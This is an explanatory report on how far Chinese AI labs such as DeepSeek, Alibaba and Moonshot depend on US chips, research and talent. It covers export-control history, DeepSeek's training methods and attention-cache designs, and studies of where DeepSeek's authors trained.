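# Chinese AI labs and their independence from US developers

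## What independence means for an AI lab

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai build the strongest artificial intelligence (AI) models outside the United States. Most of these are large language models, programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Chinese models drew worldwide attention in January 2025, when DeepSeek, a small company in Hangzhou, released its R1 model. R1 came close to the best American systems, even though the United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. In April 2026, Chan, a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee that China's best models still trailed the American leaders by several months or more (Chan, 2026). This delay, called the gap, is the time a Chinese lab takes to match a measured capability that a US model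 has already reached.

Whether Chinese AI labs are independent of US developers affects who controls how AI develops. If they could keep building advanced models regardless of what American companies and officials did, the United States could not slow or redirect the technology alone. If they rely on American chips or the outputs of American models, the United States keeps some of that power. But "independent" has several meanings, and a lab can be independent in some senses and not others.

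### What a lab needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date. A lab makes one in two stages. In pretraining, the long first stage, the model learns from very large amounts of text, typically by predicting the next word or piece of a word. Post-training then teaches it to reason, follow instructions and act. The lab needs ideas, researchers, chips, training data, money and government permission.

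Many of the ideas behind AI models are public, but a lab that had read every published paper would still have much to work out. Labs everywhere work from scaling laws, the finding that a model improves predictably as it gets more data, processing and parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts). However, Luong (2026) points out in *Two Loops*, a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, that firms have strong reasons to keep their training know-how, the design of their computing systems and the make-up of their data secret.

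Much of what researchers have to work out is engineering. A large training run uses thousands of chips in parallel for long periods. Some of the chips fail, and engineers have to design the system so that a local failure does not ruin work costing millions of dollars.

Compute is processing capacity, which depends on the number and type of chips and how long they run. Luong puts the training of Grok 4, a 2025 model from the US company xAI, at 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max. The US company Nvidia designs most of the chips that labs use for such runs. Its Hopper generation includes the H100, the H200 and two versions made for China, the H800 and the H20. Exporters need a US licence to send chips from the next generation, Blackwell, to China. Huawei's Ascend line is the main Chinese alternative. A lab can also rent chips in a data centre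 in another country, which is called remote access.

Switching away from Nvidia's chips also means leaving its software platform, CUDA. *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025), by Hugging Face, which runs a large online library of AI models, says a generation of developers learned to work with CUDA and would find it very hard to leave. Chinese chipmakers, meanwhile, cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon, from the Dutch company ASML, so they make repeated passes with older machines. Chan says this severely reduces the share of chips that work and drives up the cost of each.

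Training data comes partly from the public web. Labs add private collections, such as search results, social media feeds and scientific publications, and buy material that contractors have labelled or cleaned. They also use distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can make up for a shortage of chips or expert-written examples, but it makes the lab dependent on whoever owns the stronger model.

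US companies plan to spend far more than Chinese ones. Chan reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned a little over $53 billion across three years. China's total spending is uncertain. Luong cites one estimate for 2025 of less than $40 billion across the major cloud providers and another as high as $98 billion. Local governments in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have also offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half.

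The US and Chinese governments can both block trade in AI chips and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls, which require a licence to supply certain chips, chipmaking tools or computing services to China. These controls also cover many chips that foreign firms make with US technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2026), Beijing decides which Chinese firms may import which advanced chips, and in October 2026 it added 23 AI technologies, including large models, to its catalogue of prohibited or restricted exports.

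### Four meanings of independence

An AI lab operates independently if it has its own staff and makes its own decisions about what to study, train and release. DeepSeek does, with funding from its founder, the investor Liang Wenfeng. But it used Nvidia's H800 chips for its language model, so it still relied on an American supplier.

Self-sufficiency is the ability to continue if foreign supply stops. It varies by input and can grow. Chan reports that Chinese-made chips took 41 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had held 90 per cent or more before 2023. This market share does not measure self-sufficiency in frontier training. Hugging Face observed in October 2025 that chipmakers were designing many of the coming Chinese chips mainly for inference, or running a finished model.

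A lab has influence when others adopt what it makes, which depends largely on how it releases its work. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters, or weights, of an open-weight model, while people can use a closed model only through its developer's service or licensed hosts. Luong reports that by March 2026, Hugging Face held more than 100,000 models that developers had derived from Alibaba's Qwen family. Those developers relied on Alibaba's work whether or not Alibaba had relied on American chips.

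Control is the ability to decide what developers build or halt. A lab can have influence without control, since the maker of an open-weight model cannot recall copies that people have already made. A government can have control without building anything. In June 2026, the Trump administration directed the US developer Anthropic to suspend access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic responded by disabling access for everyone, and the Commerce Department lifted the restriction a few weeks later.

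Washington has no direct way to give DeepSeek orders. It can only cut off something DeepSeek needs, so American control over Chinese labs depends on how self-sufficient they are. A practical test is to ask, for each input, how long a lab could continue if US supply stopped tomorrow and how much quality would fall.

How much a lab would lose if it were cut off from US technology depends heavily on what it relies on. Chips in its own data centre would keep working for years, while rented chips would be gone as soon as the cloud provider closed the account. Nobody can withdraw a published method. A lab that lost access to an American model would keep the answers it had already collected but get no new ones. Staying competitive is a separate question from staying in operation, because a lab might serve its present model for years and still lack the compute to train a competitive successor.

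Stockpiles can lengthen the time Chinese labs could keep working if they lost access to new US chips. The Congressional Research Service notes that resellers of Nvidia chips typically hold far more chips than they currently sell, and that antitrust terms China set in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

Asking about one input at a time is somewhat artificial, because labs can substitute one for another. Chan thinks Chinese labs have stayed close to the American labs through some combination of efficient models, smuggled chips, computing abroad and distillation. A lab short of chips can rely more on distillation, so losing both at once would probably hurt it more than estimates of each loss alone would indicate.

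### The labs

Nine Chinese companies recur in arguments about independence. They differ in who pays for them and in how much they give away.

| Lab | Owner or funding | Main models | Release policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Private; founded and funded by Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek V series, R1 | Open weights |
| Alibaba (Qwen team) | Listed e-commerce and cloud company | Qwen | Many open-weight models; some of the largest closed |
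| Moonshot AI | Private start-up; investors include Alibaba | Kimi | Open weights for its main recent models |
| Z.ai | Spin-off of Tsinghua University; listed in Hong Kong | GLM | Mostly open weights |
| MiniMax | Start-up listed in Hong Kong | MiniMax M series | Mostly open weights |
| ByteDance | Private company that created TikTok | Doubao, Seed | Mostly closed; some open weights |
| Tencent | Listed games and messaging company | Hunyuan | Mixed |
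| Meituan | Listed food-delivery company | LongCat | Open weights |
| Huawei | Private, employee-owned maker of telecoms equipment and chips | Pangu | Mixed |

Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and Meituan can fund AI with money from their other businesses. The start-ups have less money to draw on. MiniMax raised $619 million when it went public, according to Luong, which is less than 1% of the roughly $80 billion that Chan says Microsoft spent on AI infrastructure in 2025. Z.ai faces a further obstacle because it has been on the US Entity List since January 2025. Exporters need a licence to send listed goods to the foreign organisations on that list. Huawei matters more for its chips, which it sells to other companies in the table, than for its models.

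Luong leaves open whether the Chinese preference for open weights is a strategy or an adaptation to scarce chips. The motive makes little difference to the supply test, because we can learn about a lab's influence from an open release but hardly anything about where its chips came from.

### US chip controls, 2022 to 2026

*Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes three aims of the 2022 and 2023 controls. Officials wanted to deny China advanced AI chips, stop it from obtaining or making substitutes, and limit the damage to US firms by letting them keep selling weaker chips there. The third aim conflicts with the other two because weaker chips are still useful to Chinese labs. Much of what followed was an argument over how weak a chip had to be for US firms to sell it in China.

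- 7 October 2022: The Bureau of Industry and Security unveiled the first of these controls, as WITA's *U.S. Export Controls Against China* (2024) records. They covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800 for China, with slower links between chips.
- 25 October 2023: The bureau published tighter limits based on a chip's total processing performance and its density, which caught the A800 and H800. Nvidia announced the H20 the following month.
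- 5 December 2024: The bureau published China-wide controls on high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, and on more chipmaking tools.
- 15 January 2025: The outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. The Trump administration announced in May that it would rescind it.
- 9 April 2025: US officials told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for China. NVIDIA (2025) reported a $4.5 billion charge as a result.
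- 14 July 2025: Nvidia announced that the government had promised it H20 licences, a statement that Fortune (2025) dates to that Monday. In August the bureau approved sales on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.
- 8 December 2025: President Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the government. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) gives an estimate that the H20 is six times less powerful.
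- 15 January 2026: The bureau published the H200 policy. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), case-by-case review replaced a presumption of denial. Blackwell chips stayed under the stricter policy.
- 19 November 2026: A rule on remote access to US chips took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

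The H20 episode was a small, accidental trial of the supply test. Legal sales stopped for about four months in 2025, but Chinese labs still released strong models during the stop, with Kimi K2 from Moonshot and GLM-4.5 from Z.ai both coming out in July. However, the labs still had chips they had bought earlier, and they may have begun training before sales stopped in April. Nvidia had also optimised the H20 for running models more than for training them. The episode therefore does not show how the same labs would fare after two years without new supply.

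Chinese import approval became the obstacle for Nvidia's H200 chips. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reported that the US official Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in July that very few of the chips had arrived. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent under Chinese import licences in August. Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that by early November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong without Chinese approval for large-scale import (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, Reuters report published by AsiaOne, 2026).

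The companies clearly wanted the chips. One of Reuters's sources put the price of an eight-chip H200 server in mainland China at more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. Reuters also cited a July report that Chinese officials would let firms buy limited numbers of H200s for training and wanted them to favour Chinese processors for inference. If that report is right, the officials thought Chinese chips were good enough to run models but were still willing to let labs train on American ones.

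## DeepSeek's research: what is its own and what is shared

Chinese labs depend less on American goodwill for published ideas than for chips, but they may still depend on American labs to show them which problems are worth working on. DeepSeek is a good test case because it describes its models in long technical papers and cites the work it borrows. Its main line of models includes V2 and V3 (2024), R1 (January 2025), V4 (April 2026) and V4.1-Flash (September 2026).

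### V3 and the $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek released V3, a mixture-of-experts model, in December 2024. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters to process every token (a word or piece of a word). In a mixture-of-experts model, most layers contain many small networks, called experts. A router scores every expert for each token, and the model runs only the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on any one token. The computation per token is therefore close to that of a much smaller model, although the chips still have to hold all 671 billion parameters in memory.

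Google researchers had built mixture-of-experts models years earlier and found that routers tend to send too many tokens to a few experts, which wastes the chips that hold the others. The usual remedy was to penalise uneven loads during training, but a strong penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead adds a small adjustment to each expert's score, used only to choose which experts process a token. After every training step, the system lowers the adjustment for overloaded experts and raises it for underused ones. DeepSeek also split the experts into smaller ones and set some aside to process every token.

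The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (DeepSeek, 2024) puts the cost of the training run at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those chip-hours, or a little under two months on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips. Teaching the model to handle longer texts took another 119,000, and post-training took 5,000.

That figure covers one successful run. It leaves out DeepSeek's earlier research and test runs, and it is based on a rental price rather than what DeepSeek paid for its own cluster. The number of hours is believable, however. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates from the model's size and training text that the run should need about 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations, or 2.5 million chip-hours. Luong estimates that Grok 4, released the year after DeepSeek's model, took about 170 times as many operations.

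The H800's slower links matter for a mixture-of-experts model because tokens constantly travel between the chips that hold different experts. DeepSeek wrote software that moves data while the chips are calculating, so the chips rarely wait for data. It also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit, which nobody had shown to work on a model that large. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) compares V3's 2,048 chips with rivals' clusters of tens or hundreds of thousands. The comparison somewhat favors V3 because it sets one training run against other companies' whole clusters.

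Few Chinese labs disclose this much. The table of training costs in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) lists chips, hours and dollars for V3, but none of these for Alibaba's Qwen3. Baidu gave only a chip count for its ERNIE 4.5 model, 2,016 H800s. MiniMax put the cost of the reinforcement-learning stage of its M1 model at $0.53 million, using 512 H800s. V3's cost, though good evidence about DeepSeek, is therefore weak evidence about Chinese labs in general.

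### R1 and the group method

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-preview, a model that works through a long chain of reasoning before it answers, but did not publish how it trained the model. In January 2025 DeepSeek published the training method for R1, its own reasoning model.

The recipe relies on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek, 2025) reports that the company started with V3's pretrained base and gave it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer could check, with no human examples of reasoning at this stage. The model earned reward for a correct final answer and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. Its score on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent, and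 it began to write longer answers, check its work and try other approaches. The answers from this first version, R1-Zero, were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek added thousands of example conversations and further rounds of training to make R1.

The algorithm behind this is group relative policy optimization. DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) in February 2024, seven months before o1-preview. It simplifies proximal policy optimization, a 2017 method from OpenAI that trains a second model, often as large as the first, to predict how much reward to expect. DeepSeek dropped the second model and compared each answer with other answers to the same question. For R1-Zero, the system wrote 16 answers to each question. If *rᵢ* is the reward of answer *i*, the advantage of that answer is:

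*Aᵢ* = (*rᵢ* − mean of the 16 rewards) ÷ (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, and the other 12 earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58. Training makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these numbers. On an easier question with 12 right answers, each right answer would have an advantage of only 0.58, so a right answer to the harder question counts about three times as much as one to the easier question. If all 16 answers are right or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the question.

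Two further terms keep training stable. One limits how much a single update can change the probability of an answer. The other penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version every 400 steps.

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that with this method, the chips hold two copies of the model's weights instead of three. It also describes two drawbacks. Developers often generate many more answers per question, because an answer's advantage depends entirely on the others in its group, and the group comparison can bias the advantages.

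DeepSeek found its own method, but its base model, V3, had some American influence. DeepSeek acknowledges that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. DeepSeek had already used an early R1 model to improve V3's reasoning by December 2024, about three months after OpenAI released o1-preview.

### Shrinking the attention cache

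Reasoning models write long answers, and agents (models that use software tools over many steps) have to keep track of long histories. Both strain a component called attention. For each new token, the model computes a query and compares it with a key for every earlier token. It then combines those tokens' values, giving the most weight to the tokens whose keys match best. To avoid recomputing the keys and values, the system stores them in a cache, which grows with every token and takes up scarce chip memory.

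DeepSeek has worked on this cache in almost every generation of its models. There are three ways to shrink it: making each entry smaller, keeping fewer entries, and sharing the same entries across several layers. When these methods are combined, their savings multiply.

DeepSeek's V2 and V3 reduced the amount of data stored for each token. An attention layer has many heads, each with its own keys and values. In multi-head latent attention, the model compresses the token's internal representation into one short vector and stores that, along with a small key that records position. It can reconstruct the keys and values for every head from the short vector.

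V4 also keeps fewer entries, using two kinds of attention layer in alternation. The first, Compressed Sparse Attention, works in three steps:

1. The layer merges the entries for every four tokens into one, using weights that it learned in training.
2. A small scoring network, the indexer, rates how relevant each merged entry is to the new token.
3. The layer attends only to the 1,024 best-rated entries (in V4-Pro, the larger V4 model) and to the latest 128 tokens in uncompressed form.

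The other kind, Heavily Compressed Attention, merges every 128 tokens into one entry and attends to all the entries, along with the latest 128 tokens, which are again left uncompressed. In a text of one million tokens, a sparse layer stores 250,000 merged entries and reads 1,024 of them, which gives the model a detailed view of a few passages. A heavily compressed layer stores about 7,800 entries and reads them all, which gives it a coarse view of the whole text.

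*DeepSeek-V4* (DeepSeek, 2026) reports that, with a context of one million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27 per cent of the computation per token and 10 per cent of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needs. V4-Pro achieves this although it activates more parameters per token, 49 billion against 37 billion. The savings are smaller on short texts, which need little cache anyway.

V4.1-Flash adds sharing between layers. Some layers use the entries that an earlier layer stored, and some also reuse its choice of which entries to read. The model stores most of the cache in 4-bit numbers. DeepSeek (2026) reports in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* that the main cache takes 890 bytes per token, about a quarter of the figure for V4-Flash, the smaller V4 model, and 1/437 of that for DeepSeek's first model. Multiplying out these rounded ratios gives approximate sizes for a text of one million tokens:

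| Model | Cache for one million tokens | How the figure follows |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 389 gigabytes | 437 times V4.1-Flash |
| V3.2 | about 50 gigabytes | V4-Flash needs 7 per cent of this |
| V4-Pro | about 5 gigabytes | 10 per cent of V3.2 |
| V4-Flash | 3.6 gigabytes | four times V4.1-Flash |
| V4.1-Flash | 0.89 gigabytes | 890 bytes for each token |

V1 could not handle a text that long. If it could have, the cache for a single conversation would have filled the memory of almost five H800 chips, at 80 gigabytes each. These are DeepSeek's own figures, but it released the weights of V4 and V4.1-Flash, so outsiders can measure the cache themselves.

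V4.1-Flash also activates fewer parameters per token when it processes input (8 billion) than when it generates output (16 billion). The upper 20 of its 40 layers take their main cache from the output of the lower 20, so the model can skip the upper layers for most of its input. This suits agents, which process far more text than they generate. The idea came from YOCO, a design by researchers at Microsoft and Tsinghua University.

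DeepSeek says the post-training of V4.1-Flash involved "no algorithmic innovation". The improvement came from generating more tasks and practice environments for the model. This kind of research is less distinctive, and labs with more compute have an advantage in it.

### Where V4's parts came from

DeepSeek's citations make it possible to trace most of V4's design to earlier work.

| Part of V4 | Earlier work | What DeepSeek did with it |
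|---|---|---|
| Transformer, the overall design | Google, 2017 | Kept the framework and replaced the attention layers |
| Mixture of experts | Google, 2017 and 2021 | Used smaller experts and its own load balancing |
| Prediction of several tokens at once | Meta, 2024 | Kept the version it had used in V3 |
| Hyper-connections | ByteDance | Added a constraint that stabilises training |
| Muon optimizer | Keller Jordan and colleagues in the United States, 2024; Moonshot, 2025 | Changed one step of the calculation |
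| On-policy distillation | Tsinghua and Microsoft, 2024; Thinking Machines Lab, a US start-up, 2025 | Scaled it up to more than ten teacher models |
| Limits on extreme values inside the experts | OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, 2025, among others | Used them to stop training from becoming unstable |

DeepSeek borrowed the idea of hyper-connections from ByteDance and had to repair it. In a standard Transformer, each layer adds its output to a single stream of numbers that runs through the model. ByteDance's researchers replaced this with several parallel streams and let the model learn how to mix them. When DeepSeek stacked many such layers, training often became unstable. DeepSeek solved this by requiring the numbers in each mixing matrix to be non-negative and every row and column to add up to one. Mixing can then redistribute a signal among the streams but cannot amplify it, however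 many layers there are.

Muon is an American optimizer that Chinese labs have refined together. An optimizer is the rule that turns errors into changes to a model's weights. Most optimizers adjust each weight separately, but Muon treats a whole matrix of weights together and evens out the size of the change in different directions. Jordan's group published it in 2024, and Moonshot then showed how to use it for large language models. DeepSeek adopted it for most of V4. V4.1-Flash uses a variant that updates each attention head separately, and DeepSeek says Z.ai's GLM-5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 benefited from the same change.

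DeepSeek used on-policy distillation to train V4, and every teacher was a DeepSeek model rather than an American one. The company first trained the teachers as separate specialists in areas such as mathematics, programming and agent work, using group relative policy optimization. A single student model then wrote its own answers, and at each token, training reduced the difference between the student's probabilities for every possible next token and those of the relevant specialist. Because the student learns from its own answers, it gets corrections for the mistakes it actually makes.

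These origins do not give the United States much leverage, since DeepSeek can keep using every method in the table. Some of the work, such as the joint research by Tsinghua and Microsoft, also can't be credited to a single country. DeepSeek would lose something if American labs published less, although the table suggests that Chinese labs could replace some of that research. The OpenAI entry shows that American open-weight releases help Chinese labs, just as Chinese releases help others.

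### Other labs' use of DeepSeek's methods

South Korea provides the best-documented case of DeepSeek's research shaping a foreign model. SK Telecom's *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model with 519 billion parameters, 33 billion of them active for each token. The Korean government funded the project, which aimed partly to reduce reliance on foreign proprietary models. SK Telecom trained the model from scratch rather than starting from Chinese weights, but it used DeepSeek's latent attention and method of balancing load across experts.

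SK Telecom also used the V3 paper to work out how large a model it could train. It had 1,024 of Nvidia's H200 chips for about 75 days. Chips always run well below their advertised maximum speed, so SK Telecom used the efficiency that DeepSeek had reported to estimate that each chip would carry out 3.84 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. Across all the chips for the full period, this gives a total of about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than the estimate for V3.

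SK Telecom drew on other labs' work as well as DeepSeek's. It chose its number of attention heads based on Moonshot's findings and adapted its method of stabilising training from Google's Gemma models. It also tried a form of attention that OpenAI had used, but dropped it after unreliable results in large test runs. Although the project was intended to promote national self-reliance, it used Chinese and American research and ran on American chips.

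There is much less evidence that American labs use DeepSeek's research. DeepSeek's group relative policy optimization has its own section in the textbook on reinforcement learning, and Brookings' commentary *China is running multiple AI races* says that American AI leaders have recognised genuine innovations in Chinese labs' technical reports. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the designs of their best models, so none of this shows how much they have taken from DeepSeek for them. The exchange therefore favours the closed American labs, which can read everything DeepSeek publishes, while DeepSeek learns mostly from their older papers, their open-weight releases and the behaviour of their products.

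### Who chooses the problems

DeepSeek has been more independent in its methods than in its choice of problems. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, and US labs also led in turning language models into agents. DeepSeek then found cheaper ways to do both. Its choice of tests probably also steers it toward OpenAI's problems. It assessed V4 partly on tests that OpenAI had created or helped to create, including SWE-bench Verified for software repair, BrowseComp for web research and GDPval for office work.

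Some of DeepSeek's research did not follow OpenAI's. *DeepSeekMath* shows that the company was already using reinforcement learning for mathematics before OpenAI released o1-preview, so it might have developed reasoning models without OpenAI's example, though probably later. It has also worked on the attention cache more persistently than on any problem it took from OpenAI. DeepSeek writes some tests with its own users in mind. For V4, it had people compare answers to 30 professional tasks in Chinese from 13 industries. They judged V4-Pro's answer as good as or better than the answer from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in 63 per cent of cases.

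Following other labs saves money. Finding out that long chains of reasoning are worth the expense is costly, because a lab also has to pay for all the ideas that fail. Once OpenAI was selling o1, every competitor knew that the approach worked, even without knowing how OpenAI had done it. American labs cannot keep this kind of knowledge from Chinese labs while they sell their products openly. They could delay its spread by holding back their best models, and DeepSeek would then have to do more of the expensive exploration itself.

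US export controls also influenced DeepSeek's direction, in a way US officials did not intend. The controls left the company with H800 chips, and much of the engineering in V3 was a response to the slow links between these chips. The officials wanted to hold Chinese labs back, but had no say in how the labs responded.

### Whether the labs want the same thing

Another argument for independence is that Chinese labs have different goals from American ones. According to a Brookings commentary, the United States is obsessed with a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual tasks, while Chinese developers compete on efficiency, adoption and putting AI into physical products such as phones, cars and robots. The commentary attributes this difference to Chinese companies having fewer chips and less money, and to Beijing's policies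 favouring practical use. The government's "AI Plus" initiative promotes AI in manufacturing, health care and education, and the latest five-year plan makes robots and other physical AI a target industry.

The argument describes parts of Chinese industry well. ByteDance and the manufacturer ZTE have launched a phone whose AI assistant can operate apps, and several Chinese firms are racing to mass-produce humanoid robots. The argument is much less convincing for the leading language-model labs. Brookings itself names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions who talk about AGI. These are significant exceptions, because SK Telecom copied DeepSeek's methods and Alibaba's Qwen models are widely adapted.

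DeepSeek's papers weakly support this reading. DeepSeek opens the V3 report by saying that language models are reducing the distance to AGI, but researchers often begin papers this way, so the sentence is poor evidence of the company's strategy. Its statements about efficiency are more informative. DeepSeek presents V4's efficient handling of long texts as a way to let models reason for longer, take on longer tasks, and possibly keep learning while in use. American labs are also pursuing these steps towards more capable AI.

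DeepSeek has also used more compute as it has become more efficient. By a common rule of thumb, a training run takes about six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, with 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. For V4-Pro, with 49 billion and 33 trillion, it gives about 9.7 × 10²⁴, or roughly three times as many. DeepSeek seems to have used its efficiency gains, along with the extra compute, to build a stronger model rather than to hold compute level or reduce it. This suggests that it has the same goal as its American competitors but fewer chips, and we should expect it to train larger models if it gets more chips.

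## Where the researchers come from and whether they can leave: DeepSeek and Manus

Published methods are of little use to a lab without skilled people to apply them. If Chinese labs could find such people only in American universities and companies, the United States could slow those labs down through visa rules and salaries. The long author lists on DeepSeek's papers give the best evidence of where one lab's staff trained. The clearest case of whether such people can leave China is Manus, a start-up whose founders tried to sell it to Meta.

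### DeepSeek's authors

DeepSeek credits a large share of its staff as authors. The V3 paper lists 148 people in research and engineering, 30 in data labelling, 17 in business and compliance, and two with more than one role. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, collected the 223 names on five DeepSeek papers and looked them up in OpenAlex, a free catalogue of research publications. OpenAlex had profiles for 211 of them and listed at least one institution for 201. They used these affiliations and their dates to reconstruct where each person had studied and worked.

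Of the 201 authors, 111 had only had Chinese affiliations. Another 49 had held an American one, and the other 41 had been abroad but not to the United States. Thirty-one of the 49 had a US affiliation for just one year, and only 15 still had one in 2025. Within China, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes accounted for 53 authors, Peking University for 21 and Tsinghua University for 16.

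Zegart and Johnston also tested the common belief that DeepSeek succeeded with inexperienced graduates. The median DeepSeek author had 249 citations, compared with 338 for the median author of OpenAI's o1 safety report. OpenAI's mean was about four times as high as DeepSeek's because OpenAI employed a few very famous researchers. Citations are a crude measure of skill at building models, but they don't suggest that the typical DeepSeek author was a novice.

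In June 2026 the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, published an update by the same two researchers. It adds the papers on V3.2 and V4.

| | April 2025 study | June 2026 update |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 5 | 7 |
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only Chinese affiliations | 111 (55 per cent) | 145 (54 per cent) |
| Any US affiliation | 49 (24 per cent) | 80 (30 per cent) |
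| Median citations | 249 | 681 |

According to the update, most of the earlier findings have become stronger, but the main one has not. The share of authors with entirely Chinese careers hardly changed, and the share with American experience rose. It is still remarkable that more than half of the traceable researchers behind a near-frontier model had no recorded training or work abroad.

These percentages are uncertain because some authors have no known affiliation. Their share rose from about 10 per cent in 2025 to 24 per cent, or 85 people, by 2026. The home-trained share of the full list would be 65 per cent if all 85 had spent their careers in China and 41 per cent if none had. The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because the authors whom Zegart and Johnston could not place in 2025 had very few publications and were likely to be junior staff.

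### Errors in matching names

OpenAlex has to match papers to people, and many Chinese researchers have the same name in the Latin alphabet. It seems to have sometimes merged different people. The 65 American institutions in the 2025 study include Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas, which are unlikely places to find so many future language-model engineers. The study also lists DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, among the researchers who moved back and forth between China and the United States. The usual account of Liang's career includes no American jobs, only degrees from Zhejiang University and an investment fund in Hangzhou.

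The figures for the 31 people who appear on every paper are another reason for caution. Anyone on all seven papers was also on the first five, so both versions of the study should be describing the same 31 people. Yet the number with only Chinese affiliations fell from 14 in 2025 to 10 in 2026. A few may have gained a foreign affiliation through new work, but changes to the catalogue's records seem a more likely cause.

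Wrong matches of this kind would exaggerate how much time DeepSeek's authors spent abroad. They would also inflate citation counts, since a merged profile combines the citations of two or more people. Both errors could affect the update's claim that the 80 authors with American affiliations are the most accomplished in the pool, with an average of 4,108 citations. Some of them may appear to have American affiliations and high citation counts because their profiles were wrongly merged with other people's.

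There is also an error in the other direction, because OpenAlex takes affiliations mostly from the addresses authors give on papers and can miss a degree, internship or industry job that led to no publication. An engineer who spent three years at a Californian company without publishing would appear to have trained only in China. It is hard to know which error is larger, and "more than half" is about as precise as the evidence allows.

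### The researchers who stayed in America

Zegart and Johnston conclude that American institutions train researchers who then leave. In their 2026 update, 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. By contrast, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025), in *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, found that most of the researchers they tracked had stayed. Their study for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, started from 675 researchers whose papers the AI conference NeurIPS had accepted in 2019. Of these, 100 had a first degree from China and were working or studying at a US institution. Six years later, 87 of the 100 were still at US institutions, 10 had moved to China and 3 had gone elsewhere.

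The two results are compatible because the studies chose their subjects differently. Zegart and Johnston began with people who had written a Chinese company's papers, so they could hardly have found many who had settled in America. Suppose all ten of the researchers who went back to China in the Carnegie study had joined DeepSeek. A study of DeepSeek's authors would then have found that all ten had returned, although 87 per cent of the original group had stayed. The Hoover figures describe the make-up of one lab's staff. The Carnegie figure is a much better guide to the chance that a Chinese researcher in America will go home.

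However, it is a guide to only one generation. The 100 people had already reached the United States by 2019, and younger researchers may not be going at all. Among the 2019 authors with Chinese first degrees, 56 per cent were at US institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones. When the Paulson Institute repeated the survey with NeurIPS papers from 2022, the share of authors with Chinese first degrees had risen from 29 per cent to nearly half. The share of all authors at Chinese institutions had risen from 11 to 28 per cent, and the share at US institutions had fallen from 59 to 42 per cent. The institute noted that more Chinese graduates were staying in China but did not say how many.

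China's AI workforce thus seems to have grown mainly because people who would once have left now stay, and only slightly because emigrants have returned. Sheehan and Zhuang explain that five or ten years ago, a Chinese researcher who wanted to work at the forefront of AI had few places to do it at home, and now there are several.

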